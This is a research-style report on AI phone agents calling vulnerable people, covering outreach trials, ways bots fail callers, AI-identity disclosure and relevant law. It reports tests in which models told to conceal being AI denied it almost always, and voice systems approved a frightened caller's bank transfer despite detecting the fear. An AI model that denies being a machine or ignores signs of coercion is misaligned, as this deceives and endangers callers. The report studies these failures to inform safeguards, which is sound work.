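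Blood pressure checks also fit into a short call. HealthDay's *Voice-Based AI Enables Collection of BP Measurements at Home* (2025) describes a project at Emory in Atlanta in which a voice agent contacted 2,000 patients whose records lacked evidence of controlled blood pressure. It asked them for a recent reading or had them take one during the call. McKay Crowley of Guidehealth, a company in Dallas, and colleagues presented the results at an American Heart Association conference and reported that the calls improved performance on the star ratings by which the US government grades private Medicare plans. That benefits the insurer first. The patient benefits only if the software hears the reading correctly and a doctor acts on it. The software could mishear, because "one fifteen", a healthy reading, sounds like "one fifty", an unhealthy one, over a phone line.

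A call in their own language can also give privacy to people who speak little English. In *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026) prepared a Turkish version of Dora, a voice agent that phones patients three to four weeks after cataract surgery. The existing English version asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters. Fixed rules turn the answers into a pass or fail, and a clinician reviews the result.

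No Turkish-speaking patient had received a follow-up call at this stage. In May 2025, seven adults with limited English met for two hours at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and listened to a recording of Dora talking to a volunteer. The moderator told them only afterwards that the voice was an AI. They described interpreters who arrived late, left out details or ended calls abruptly, and grown-up children who were tired of translating. Some wanted to discuss their health without a relative or an interpreter listening. One could not read or write and had poor eyesight, so speaking was easier than using an app.

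Seven people recruited by a community charity said they would accept automated hospital calls for routine checks, with conditions. They wanted advance notice from the hospital, slower speech, a clear standard accent, tolerance for regional dialects and a clinician for anything complicated. Sevgi and colleagues acknowledge that this group cannot represent isolated patients who have no such contacts. A planned trial in ten languages should show whether the software can understand patients' answers.

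### A relative's voice, with consent

Some developers have given the bot the voice of someone the person knows. Noufi and Ravi (2026), in *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices*, had a voice agent call people aged 65 and over once a week for eight weeks, in the cloned voice of a relative or friend the participant had chosen. Of the 49 people who enrolled, 36 started, and all 36 stayed to the end. They completed 284 of 288 scheduled calls, and the researchers recorded no adverse events.

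The completion rate is a poor measure of how much people wanted the calls, because the researchers paid them to take part. In the three weeks after the paid period, participants could ring the agent themselves, and 8 of the 36 did, making 10 calls in total. Participants reported less isolation and loneliness, but the change was not statistically significant. Without a control group, the study could not have shown that the calls caused even a significant improvement, since people who join a study when they are feeling low may feel better eight weeks later anyway.

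Participants had more trouble with the identity of the voice than with the agent's personality or its memory of earlier calls. They responded best to the voices of siblings and adult children, but only four people heard a sibling's voice, and Noufi and Ravi treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test. When an agent asks about the garden in a daughter's voice rather than a generic one, the listener has to keep in mind that the daughter isn't there and won't know the answer the next time she calls. That would be hardest for people with memory loss, who are also among the people families might be most tempted to sign up for such calls.

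The biggest practical obstacle was finding people to lend their voices. More important for fraud, the calls accustom an older person to hearing software speak in a relative's voice on the phone. Noufi and Ravi do not report whether participants became more or less wary of such voices.

### Four ways a bot fails its caller

**Mishearing.** A speech recogniser picks the words that best fit the sound, based on the speech it was trained on. When a caller has slurred speech after a stroke, or an accent that the training recordings lacked, the recogniser usually still produces ordinary words. In a cascade, the language model then receives clean text that may give no hint that the recogniser was guessing. Even with Popoca Moran and colleagues' fluent speaker, the two cascades misheard 5 to 6 percent of words. If errors fell at random, a ten-word sentence would be transcribed correctly only a little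 over half the time at a 6 percent error rate, and about a quarter of the time at 12 percent.

The outreach evaluations do not break down recognition errors by accent or speech impairment, so they cannot show which groups are misheard most. Leybzon and colleagues found several moments in their survey calls when the software understood muffled or accented speech that human reviewers struggled with. They also warn that people may hang up when errors make them repeat themselves.

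Callers cannot reread a spoken answer. When AARP asked the Social Security bot how to estimate a benefit, the bot sent the caller to the website and didn't mention reaching a person. Asked again, it gave a 75-word reply that began with a web address and a rule about when to apply for retirement benefits. The instruction to say "agent" came at the sixtieth word and applied only to people who could not apply online or who wanted survivors' or death benefits. A caller with poor working memory has to remember all this while deciding which condition applies.

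Shorter calls and software that detects silence would help. Leybzon and colleagues' survey bot asked people either 123 questions or 46. Of those who answered at least one question, 57 percent finished the long version, compared with 73 percent across both versions together. In a later interview, people who got the short version rated the bot more favourably. Before the main survey, the researchers programmed the bot to speak up when a conversation stalled. This prompt could hurry somebody who needs ten seconds to find a word, so how long the bot waits before speaking matters as much as the prompt itself.

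**Difficulty reaching a person.** The problems above are tolerable if callers can easily leave the bot for a person. The Social Security line allows this, but only if the caller knows a particular word and the software recognises it. A key that always works would help people whose speech the software can't follow, but McGing's key presses did nothing. Callers also need to reach someone with the time and authority to act.

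A human clerk who hears a caller crying will usually ask what's wrong, whatever the caller says. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested whether four current systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba do the same. These systems take in sound directly rather than working from a transcript, so they have access to the caller's tone. In one scenario, the model played an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call, and a crying caller insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems closed the call as routine in all five runs, just as they did when the caller was calm.

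In another test, the systems played a bank officer confirming an $8,400 transfer with a caller who sounded frightened. They approved it in 19 of 20 runs. When researchers asked directly, three of the four systems could reliably tell when a recording sounded distressed or frightened, so they could detect the fear but did not act on it.

Bartelds and colleagues then told the systems not to rely on the words alone when the voice signalled distress or coercion. In the transfer scenario, this instruction raised escalations of frightened calls from 1 to 15 out of 20, though each system also failed to approve one of its five calm calls. The instruction barely helped the crying caller, as the systems kept the line open in only one of 20 runs. The callers were synthetic and each condition had only five runs per system, but five human listeners correctly identified the emotion in every clip, and the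 results were almost unanimous.

The transfer scenario matters for fraud as much as for service. A grandmother who has just heard a clone of her grandson's voice sobbing may call her bank within minutes to move the money, after the scammer has told her to say that everything is fine. If a bot answers and relies on her words, she won't speak to an employee, one of the few people who might have noticed the fear in her voice.

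### Do routine bot calls teach people to trust automated callers?

Legitimate service bots could plausibly make people more vulnerable to phone fraud. Someone whose hospital, insurer and pension office all call using friendly software will find an automated call less strange, and a criminal can buy much the same voice. In an experiment by Tu and colleagues, knowing how the IRS contacts people helped staff reject fake tax calls, but such knowledge protects people only while real institutions keep contacting them the same way. Social Security made 23.8 million callbacks in fiscal 2025, so it is no longer safe to teach people that it never calls.

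People who have wasted an hour on a bad bot may instead learn to hang up on all of them. One of the Turkish-speaking patients in London said they usually put the phone down when a machine speaks English, and many people hung up on Leybzon and colleagues' survey bot during its introduction. Hanging up on every bot is close to the constant suspicion that Gausen and colleagues warn of, and it would protect people from automated fraud but not from a human impostor.

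None of the outreach projects here tested either effect. Bhimani and colleagues counted connections, accepted kits and minutes, Leybzon and colleagues measured completion and satisfaction, and Noufi and Ravi measured feasibility and loneliness. A test would need to randomly assign people to receive months of genuine bot calls or none, then call both groups with a harmless imitation of a fraud, as Yu and colleagues did in Chicago with an invented pension agency. Comparing a bot that asks for personal details with one that never does would be especially useful, because the habit of answering such questions may be more dangerous than the habit of talking to machines.

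The patients in London wanted the hospital to tell them beforehand that a call was coming, and the caller to quote their hospital number or a PIN agreed in advance. One said they would talk to the machine once it gave the number. These arrangements with the hospital would give patients a reason to trust the call whether a person or a machine was speaking, but a hospital number would not protect them if criminals had stolen the records.

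## Does telling people they are talking to a machine protect them?

A patient who hears her hospital number at the start of a call has some reason to believe that the hospital is calling, but she may not know whether she is talking to a nurse or a program. Laws in the EU and California now require disclosure that the voice is a machine in many cases. Disclosure could protect people by letting them ask for a person before making an important decision, and by leading them to give less weight to sympathy or pressure from software. This only works if they hear the disclosure, understand it and act on it.

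### Four forms of disclosure

The simplest way to tell people is an opening statement in which the bot says it is automated. The statement lasts only a few seconds, and the listener may miss it while turning down the television or finding a hearing aid. Whoever sets up the bot also decides whether to include it. In *AI agents now disclose themselves at call start* (2026), the phone-bot company Zeeg announced that its new bots come with a disclosure already written into the greeting, which customers can edit. Without an opening statement, a listener may take a while to notice that the caller is a bot. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio presenter in Brisbane who needed several minutes to realise that "Daniel", a caller who wanted to talk about property sales, was software.

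Gausen and colleagues favour letting a model play any part its operator gives it, as long as it admits to being AI whenever someone asks directly. They want developers to build this into the model itself, because an operator can delete an opening disclosure. They decided against a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always prompt the admission. People would need to know the phrase, an English one would serve speakers of other languages badly, and attackers would know exactly what to disable. Their scheme would not protect people who never think to ask, and they give kidnapping calls with cloned voices as an example.

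Reminders during the call would reach someone who missed the disclosure at the start, forgot it, or took the phone from a spouse. Gausen and colleagues worry that regular reminders would spoil role-play and companionship apps, where users want the illusion, but this hardly applies to a call about a blood test. A better reason to limit reminders is that people stop noticing a message they hear too often, so a reminder is most useful just before the bot asks for personal details or a decision.

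The voice itself can also carry a mark. In early 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan proposed in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* that every talking AI should pass its voice through a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks of *Doctor Who* their voices. A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady low tone. For one component of the voice at frequency $f$ and a tone of 30 hertz, the product is

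$$\cos(2\pi f t)\,\cos(2\pi \cdot 30\, t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(2\pi (f-30)\, t\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(2\pi (f+30)\, t\big)$$

A component at 1,000 hertz therefore turns into two, at 970 and 1,030 hertz, which together sound like a harsh flutter. Mixing some of this altered sound into the original voice produces the robot effect. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz at a strength of at least 20 percent. A landline carries nearly all the altered components, though not a 30-hertz hum itself, so the effect should survive the call.

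Distorting a machine's voice to mark it as artificial works in any language and in a one-second clip, and listeners do not have to remember a spoken disclosure. Schneier and Raghavan maintain that the speech stays intelligible, but they report no listening tests, and some readers of Schneier on Security disagreed. One with slightly poor hearing found the stronger of two samples almost too garbled to understand, so the distortion could make hard-of-hearing people miss part of a message. Others thought the samples sounded like a bad connection. That is a serious flaw on the phone, because people used to bad lines would not take the sound as a sign of a machine.

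### Do models admit to being AI when someone asks?

Gausen and colleagues tested whether models already answer honestly when asked if they are machines. They put 20 versions of the question to six text models under 35 sets of instructions, repeating each combination ten times, for 7,000 cases per model. They also asked two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, by voice. Six synthetic voices spoke each question, for 42,000 cases per model.

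The AI Security Institute followed this with a larger test, *RealityTest* (2026), of 17 text models and 6 speech models. For its questions, 784 people in 49 countries wrote or spoke in five languages. The researchers then tested the three best models of each kind under different instructions. The table shows how often models identified themselves as AI when asked directly.

| Instructions to the model | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, six best models, text and speech |
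|---|---|---|
| No particular role | Nearly 100% for most, much lower for Hume's EVI | 75–91% |
| A role to play | Under 50% for most | 52–78% |
| To hide that it is AI | Under 1.5% for all | 3–27% |

A service bot always has a role, so the middle row comes closest to an ordinary customer call. The bottom row shows that an operator's instructions can almost completely suppress a bot's admission that it is a machine. Even when Gausen and colleagues added an instruction to disclose alongside the one to conceal, admissions stayed below 25 percent.

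In *RealityTest*, models were given roles such as a bank's customer service agent, and the rate at which they admitted to being machines in text ranged from 8 to 92 percent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and its Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 admitted it in 86 percent of cases, but the older GPT-4o did so in 13 percent. Google's models were among the lowest. The speech models ranged from 10 to 57 percent. OpenAI released GPT-Live after both tests, so these figures may not describe the newest phone agents.

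It is unclear whether voice makes models less honest about being AI. In the first test, GPT-4o admitted to being AI more often by voice than in text. In *RealityTest*, the four models tested in both voice and text scored 1 to 10 percentage points lower by voice, although the spoken and written questions differed.

The wording of the question affected the answers more than the choice of model did. In speech, phrasing accounted for 37 percent of the variation in answers, the model for 10 percent, and the language for very little. This is a problem because most people ask indirectly. When participants were asked what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a machine, only 31 percent gave a direct question. Some asked personal questions, such as whether the speaker was married. Others set a task, and 37 percent did not probe the speaker's identity at all.

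Of the 1,196 spoken questions, 396 (33 percent) were direct. Multiplying this by the rates for the best and worst speech models gives a rough idea of how many unsure people would get an honest answer to a direct question at the first attempt:

$$0.33 \times 0.57 \approx 0.19 \qquad\qquad 0.33 \times 0.10 \approx 0.03$$

Some people would ask again, and some would learn the truth from the answer to an indirect question. But the participants had been told to find out whether they were talking to a machine, and a polite caller who half suspects it may not ask anything. An honest answer on request helps, but it can't replace telling people at the start of the call.

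### What disclosure costs the organisation

Organisations that disclose that a caller is a machine risk losing sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a bot or a person. The calls offered loan renewals (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*). A bot that did not disclose what it was sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers became curt and rated the same bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

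Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of sales. That suits the seller, but a customer who learns about the machine after deciding can't take it into account. A lost sale doesn't necessarily harm the customer either, since some of those who turned down the renewal may have been better off without the debt.

The penalty for disclosure was much smaller in a newer experiment by Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. A voice bot called 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, and disclosure at the start cut the probability of a response by about 11 percent. The experiments differ too much to show that people have grown used to bots. Truck drivers depend on the platform for work, so they have more reason to stay on the line than people who get an unexpected sales call.

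Xu and colleagues also gave the bot filler words and interjections. Drivers responded more often, talked 24.9 percent longer and were more likely to say they would take the job, and these gains held when the bot also disclosed that it was a machine. Drivers gave more information to the bot with fillers, too. This helps a dispatcher who needs drivers, but it reveals a weakness in disclosure, because a bot can say it is a machine and then regain the lost trust by sounding human. The humanlike manner continues for the whole call after a three-second announcement, which matters most for someone who is lonely or forgets easily.

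Neither experiment shows how many patients a hospital would lose by disclosing. Many people hung up on Leybzon and colleagues' survey bot during its introduction, which included disclosure, but no comparison group heard an introduction without it. Some may have hung up because of how the bot sounded. In the previous trial, when the bot had more technical faults, only 42 percent got past the introduction, compared with 59 percent later.

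Explaining why an AI is calling might keep more people on the line. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial with 8,000 customers of a technology company to test whether a bot books more appointments when it gives a reason, such as getting the customer an earlier date. They have not posted any results. It is also unclear from the registration whether the comparison group learns that the caller is an AI. If it does not, the trial will not separate the effect of the explanation from that of disclosure.

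Disclosure may also protect people by weakening a caller's influence over them. Choi and colleagues compared AI and human callers who chased late payments for a Chinese lender. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds, but they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay. Those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. But they did not vary disclosure, so their results can't show that telling people they are talking to a machine would have this effect.

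### Remembering a label and acting on it

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether disclosure weakens persuasion, though in typed chats rather than phone calls. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card and a permanent banner stating that the bot was an AI. A third group also read that the bot's goal was to change their opinion, and saw its instructions.

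| Disclosure | Average shift towards the bot's position (points out of 100) | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 29.5% recalled an AI label they had never seen |
| AI label | 13.1 | 97.8% recalled the label |
| AI label and persuasive purpose | 6.3 | 79.1% recalled the purpose |

Almost everyone noticed the AI label, but it made no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. In each group, including the one that saw no label, 98 to 99 percent knew this. That may also be why so many people who saw no label remembered one. The statement of purpose, which did give people new information, halved the effect.

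These results may not carry over to the phone. A humanlike voice can pass for a person, so people may not know the caller is a machine until they are told. That would help explain why disclosure mattered so much in the sales calls and so little in the chats. But a spoken disclosure is harder to take in than the card, which participants had to keep on screen for at least ten seconds, or the banner, which stayed in view throughout. The researchers also screened out people who failed attention checks, and only 14 percent of the participants were 65 or older.

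How much this matters can be estimated from the experiment itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr calculated that, if the statement of purpose affected only those who remembered it, it reduced the shift by 8.57 points for each of them. About 78 percent remembered it because of the disclosure, so the average reduction across the group was

$$0.777 \times 8.57 \approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

If only 40 percent of listeners (an illustrative figure) took in the same statement on the phone, the reduction would be about 3.4 points, since a disclosure is unlikely to protect anyone who doesn't take it in.

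Even when people understand a disclosure, it protects them less than one might expect. In the automated-call experiment described earlier, many people who noticed they were talking to a machine gave it the protected information anyway. On a sales call, the customer may need to hear both that the caller is a computer and that its job is to get them to renew the loan. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the honesty of such a statement depends on the organisation that writes it, so they want it to be binding and open to audit.

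### Fitting the disclosure to the person

Adaptive disclosure varies the wording and speed because one sentence at one speed will not reach everyone. A service bot could use the following procedure.

1. Every caller hears the same short opening, which names the organisation, states that the voice is a computer, gives the reason for the call and explains how to reach a person.
2. The bot then listens for particular events in the conversation that suggest the opening has not got through.
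3. It changes the wording, pace, timing or channel to suit the event.
4. It checks whether the person has understood.
5. It repeats the disclosure before asking for personal details or a decision.
6. After two failed checks, it stops and passes the call to a member of staff.

The choice of signals matters most, because a bad signal would miss people or wrongly single them out. Events that anyone can observe are safer signals than guesses about the person.

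| Event on the call | Change |
|---|---|
| The person asks the bot to repeat itself | Fewer and different words, with longer pauses |
| The person answers in another language | Start the disclosure again in that language |
| The person treats the bot as human | Correct this at once |
| Somebody else takes the phone | Repeat the opening |
| The person stays silent for a long time | Wait, then offer a letter, a text message or a call from staff |

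The third event needs a broader rule than the one Gausen and colleagues propose. Their rule requires a model to disclose that it is an AI if someone asks whether it is human, but not if the question is about its role or implies a human past. Someone who asks the bot whether it was the nurse on the ward last week is asking about a role, but the question also shows that they think they are talking to a person. Staying in role may be harmless in a game, but on a hospital call it would confirm that mistake.

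Tone of voice would be an unreliable trigger. The voice systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested mentioned a crying caller's distress more often when told to pay attention to how the caller sounded, but they hardly ever acted on it. A bot might therefore say that someone sounds confused and carry on as before.

It is hard to check whether people have understood the disclosure. People say "yes" to be polite, and asking whether they remember the disclosure is also unreliable, since nearly a third of the people who were shown no label in the chat experiment remembered one. An open question, such as "Who do you think is calling?", is harder to answer with a polite yes. Nurses use a similar technique, called teach-back, in which patients explain instructions in their own words. But the bot has to understand the reply, and it may be worst at recognising the speech of the people it most needs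 to check on.

### A call to a man who hears badly

Suppose a hospital's bot calls Frank, who is 79 and wears a hearing aid, on his landline to confirm an appointment. It says it is a computer calling for the hospital about Tuesday and that he can press zero for a member of staff. Frank hears only "hospital" and "Tuesday" and says "Pardon?"

If the bot repeated the sentence in the same way, he would probably miss the same sounds. Instead, it tries telling him in two shorter sentences, with a pause between them, that it is a computer and not a person. "Computer" is a better choice than "AI", which is so short that he could easily mistake it for "I" or a name. The bot speaks more slowly but does not shout, because a louder signal can distort without making the missing consonants clearer.

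Frank replies, "Yes, yes, Tuesday." This confirms only that he heard the day. The bot says the line may not be clear and asks who he thinks he is speaking to. He says it must be the nurse. Because he has misunderstood, the bot corrects him and doesn't ask for his date of birth or medicines. It offers him a call from a nurse or a letter, and he chooses the letter.

If he had said "a machine", the bot could have confirmed the appointment and repeated the disclosure before asking about his medicines. Either way, it would have asked whether he wanted the hospital to note that he prefers letters. The note would have recorded his request rather than a guess about his hearing.

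The procedure fails if the zero key doesn't work or no staff are free, and a text message would be useless on many landlines. It also can't prove to Frank that the hospital is calling, because a fraudster could copy every step.

### How much of this has anyone tested?

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but mostly with other people or for other purposes.

| Part | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
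|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Sales and freight calls | Whether listeners understood it |
| Honest answer on request | Tests of models | Whether it helps callers |
| Statement of purpose | Typed chats | Any test by phone |
| Robotic voice | Audio samples only | Any listening test, above all with hard-of-hearing people |
| Adjusting the message to the situation | Storyboards shown to older adults | Live calls |
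| Using events as triggers and checking understanding | None for disclosure | Any trial |

*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) showed 140 older adults storyboards in which a home voice assistant gave a fictional man called Arthur reminders or emergency alerts and explained why. In emergencies, participants rated explanations based on what was happening in the house above those based on past conversations. They also preferred a warm manner. This supports fitting the message to the situation, but participants were judging scenes about someone else, and they would not necessarily have understood the explanations they liked. A warm manner should also be used with care, because the freight experiment suggests that people give more information to a more humanlike bot.

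In a trial, researchers would need to randomly assign people who hear badly, have memory problems or speak the language poorly to the standard opening or the adaptive one. They should ask participants the next day who had called, and record how often they gave away details that the bot had no reason to request. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on warnings in AI chats that separately measures whether people notice manipulation and whether they comply with it. The experiment excluded people who did not speak English, but a phone trial would have to include them.

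### Objections to adaptive disclosure

Systems that try to work out a person's age or impairment from their voice are intrusive and prone to error. Suppose one caller in 20 hears badly, and software spots 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 callers, it would flag 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so most of the people it flagged would hear well.

*FEND* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a person or another machine has answered a call, sensibly limits how often a detector may mistake a person for a machine, because that mistake can mean talking over the person or hanging up on them. The paper regards a detector that catches no machines within that limit as unfit for use.

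A bot that responds to what callers say avoids most of the guesswork about why they are struggling. It can slow down when someone says "Pardon?", whether the cause is deafness, a bad line or background noise. This also keeps the opening of the call short. Zeeg tells customers whose bots use emotion recognition that an extra disclosure applies, so using it to detect confusion adds to what a confused caller has to listen to.

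Even a log of events can reveal that a customer is vulnerable. A note that someone needed everything repeated five times is in effect a record of poor hearing or memory, and a criminal who stole such logs could use them to choose targets. Organisations should delete these logs soon after the call and keep only the preferences that people have asked them to record.

Special treatment can also demean people. People dislike being spoken to slowly because they sound old, and a question about who is calling can sound like a test for dementia. Giving everyone a plain opening reduces the need for special treatment, and the bot can blame any difficulty on the line or its own wording, as it did with Frank. Offering people a choice of slower speech or a letter is better than deciding for them. Someone with memory loss may still find a third correction humiliating, so an early transfer to a member of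 staff is kinder than another check.

Finally, criminals will not disclose that a voice is synthetic. Schneier and Raghavan concede this but argue that their proposal is still worthwhile because most synthetic voices will come from large companies' services. Gausen and colleagues hope that models trained to disclose that they are AI would at least force criminals to make some effort. Their own results suggest that the effort would be very small, and a criminal can also choose a model without that training.

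Disclosure by honest organisations could help criminals. If every bank and hospital bot announces itself, people may come to assume that a voice with no announcement, or without the robotic flutter, is human. One reader of Schneier's essay similarly argued that limits on honest companies' voices would leave people more vulnerable to criminals. None of the experiments here tests this. Organisations could reduce the risk by never presenting disclosure as a sign that a call is safe.

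A truthful answer can also mislead. In a family-emergency scam, the "lawyer" who takes over from the cloned grandson may well be human, and so may a fraudster who speaks through voice conversion. A frightened grandmother who asks either of them whether she is talking to a real person can get a truthful yes and may then send the money.

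## What does the law require of automated callers?

A scammer who clones a grandson's voice breaks fraud laws much older than the technology. Newer rules cover automated calls whether or not the caller intends fraud. American law mostly controls whether an automated caller may call at all. EU law largely leaves that question to existing marketing rules and focuses on what a machine must tell the person it talks to.

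### Consent in the United States

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) dates from 1991, when robocalls played recordings. It bars callers from using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call a mobile phone unless the person called has consented beforehand or there is an emergency. Home landlines have similar protection, but the FCC can make exceptions for them. One exception lets campaigns and charities play recorded messages to a landline up to three times in 30 days without consent. An older person who has only a landline is therefore less protected from these calls than someone with a mobile phone.

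Congress did not define "artificial". In its February 2024 ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, the FCC decided that AI-generated voices, including clones, are artificial because no person is speaking the words. It also rejected the defence that a voice agent is equivalent to a live employee. An earlier ruling had found that calls made with soundboards, on which a worker clicks recorded phrases during a call, were not exempt despite the worker's presence.

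A business that uses a synthetic voice must get consent before it calls, in writing if the call is marketing. The caller must state at the start who is responsible for the call, and marketing calls must offer a way to opt out. None of these rules requires the caller to disclose that the voice is synthetic.

The ruling leaves two gaps. The first is that the TCPA covers only outgoing calls, so it does not apply to the Social Security bot, which answers calls, or to a fraudster's bot that answers when a victim rings the number in a fake letter. The second is voice conversion. The FCC's reasoning fits it poorly because a person speaks the words, although the ruling also covers technology that makes a caller sound like a real person.

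In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in TCPA cases need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Most judges would probably still treat fully synthetic speech as artificial, since the ordinary meaning of the word covers it. How judges read the word matters because people can sue for $500 per unlawful call, and a court can raise this to $1,500 for deliberate violations. These damages threaten companies that have money to pay them, but not anonymous gangs.

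### The disclosure rule that the FCC proposed

In August 2024, the FCC proposed further rules in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which has almost the same title as the ruling. The proposal would have required callers to disclose at the start of each call that they were using AI, and to tell people, when asking for consent, that it might cover AI-generated calls. The commission asked whether a special tone should accompany the notice at the start of the call, and whether people would learn anything useful from it beyond the caller's name.

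The same FCC proposal would have exempted calls by people who need a synthetic voice to speak on the phone from the consent requirement, if the calls contained no advertising. On a strict reading of the TCPA, a man who has lost his speech to motor neurone disease needs consent before he rings a friend's mobile with software that reads out his typing. The FCC also asked whether scammers might abuse the exemption.

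Comments closed in October 2024, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the disclosure rule since. Under its Republican majority, the commission has moved towards fewer rules. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* describes proposals from October 2025 to delete several protections, including the rule that telemarketers must let the phone ring for at least 15 seconds or four rings. Someone who walks with a frame may need all of that time to reach the phone. The proposals would also delete the rule that limits abandoned calls, in which the phone rings but nobody speaks, to 3 percent of a telemarketer's total.

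Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and improve polling, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer warned of deepfakes that mimic recognisable voices in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the election, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

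### Impersonation rules and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission's Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses has applied since April 2024. It bans posing as a government body or a company, by any means, and lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court. The FTC reported five cases under the rule in its first year.

The FTC's impersonation rule does not cover posing as someone's grandson, though a fake lawyer in the same family-emergency call might break it by claiming to speak for a court or a real law firm. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also proposed making companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, an impersonator would use. Both were still proposals in 2025.

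Several states have added rules of their own, and they differ in when the caller has to mention AI.

| State law | When it applies | What people must be told |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Code, section 2874 | A machine dials and plays a prerecorded message to someone who has not agreed to such calls | A live person must first name the organisation, ask whether to go on and disclose any artificial voice |
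| California Health and Safety Code, section 1339.75 | A clinic uses generative AI to communicate with a patient about their health | At the start and end of a call, that AI generated it, and how to reach a human |
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025 | A customer clearly asks whether they are talking to a human | That they are talking to AI. Doctors and other licensed professionals must disclose it unasked in high-risk conversations |

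The first California law may not cover voice agents. Legislators added words about artificial voices to an old statute on recorded messages, and the change took effect in January 2025. A voice agent composes its speech during the call, so a company could argue that it plays no prerecorded message. California's better-known 2018 bot law applies only online, and only to bots that mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote.

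Utah's rule for ordinary businesses resembles the proposal by Gausen and colleagues that models should admit to being AI when asked. Both rely on people asking, and most people in the *RealityTest* experiment did not ask directly. Some states already require callers to identify themselves and get permission to continue within 10 to 30 seconds, according to the National Law Review, so an AI disclosure would have to fit into that time along with the caller's name and purpose.

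American law protects older people mainly by increasing penalties after they have been harmed. Under section 2326 of the federal criminal code, a court can add up to five years to a sentence for telemarketing fraud, or up to ten if the offender targeted people over 55 or defrauded at least ten of them. In California, section 3345 of the Civil Code lets a court triple certain penalties when an unfair or deceptive business practice harms older or disabled people.

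### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A clinic or bank that buys a finished bot is usually a "deployer" and has different duties. For example, Article 50(4) requires it to disclose any deep fake it uses, including a cloned voice that would pass for real.

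The duty does not apply when it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are talking to an AI. Recital 132, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, adds that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A recital cannot create a duty, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this recital broadly. A provider whose system may talk to any member of the public has to consider older and disabled people, even if it is not aimed at them. The Commission also says that providers can't rely on the "obvious" exception when such people may be on the line. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning, but they are unusually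 specific about phone calls:

- The bot should disclose in words at the start. A tone alone is not enough, and neither is calling itself an "assistant".
- It should also disclose whom it is acting for.
- Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier conversations, such as those with vulnerable people or about health or money.
- It must disclose again if someone asks what it is, or if the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this.
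- If a second person takes the phone, that person must be informed too.

These points cover much of the adaptive disclosure described in the previous section, and the Commission shares the concern about too many reminders.

The strongest protection for vulnerable people is Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or is designed to, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Intent is not required. A bot that wears down people with dementia until they renew an expensive contract could be illegal even if it announces that it is AI. Poor command of the language is not a listed vulnerability, although a recent migrant might qualify through their social or economic situation.

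Legislators changed some of the Act's dates in July 2026 with an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, but the duty to disclose a voice agent took effect as planned.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclosure by voice agents and labelling of deep fakes (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks in synthetic speech (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
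| Main duties for high-risk uses, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

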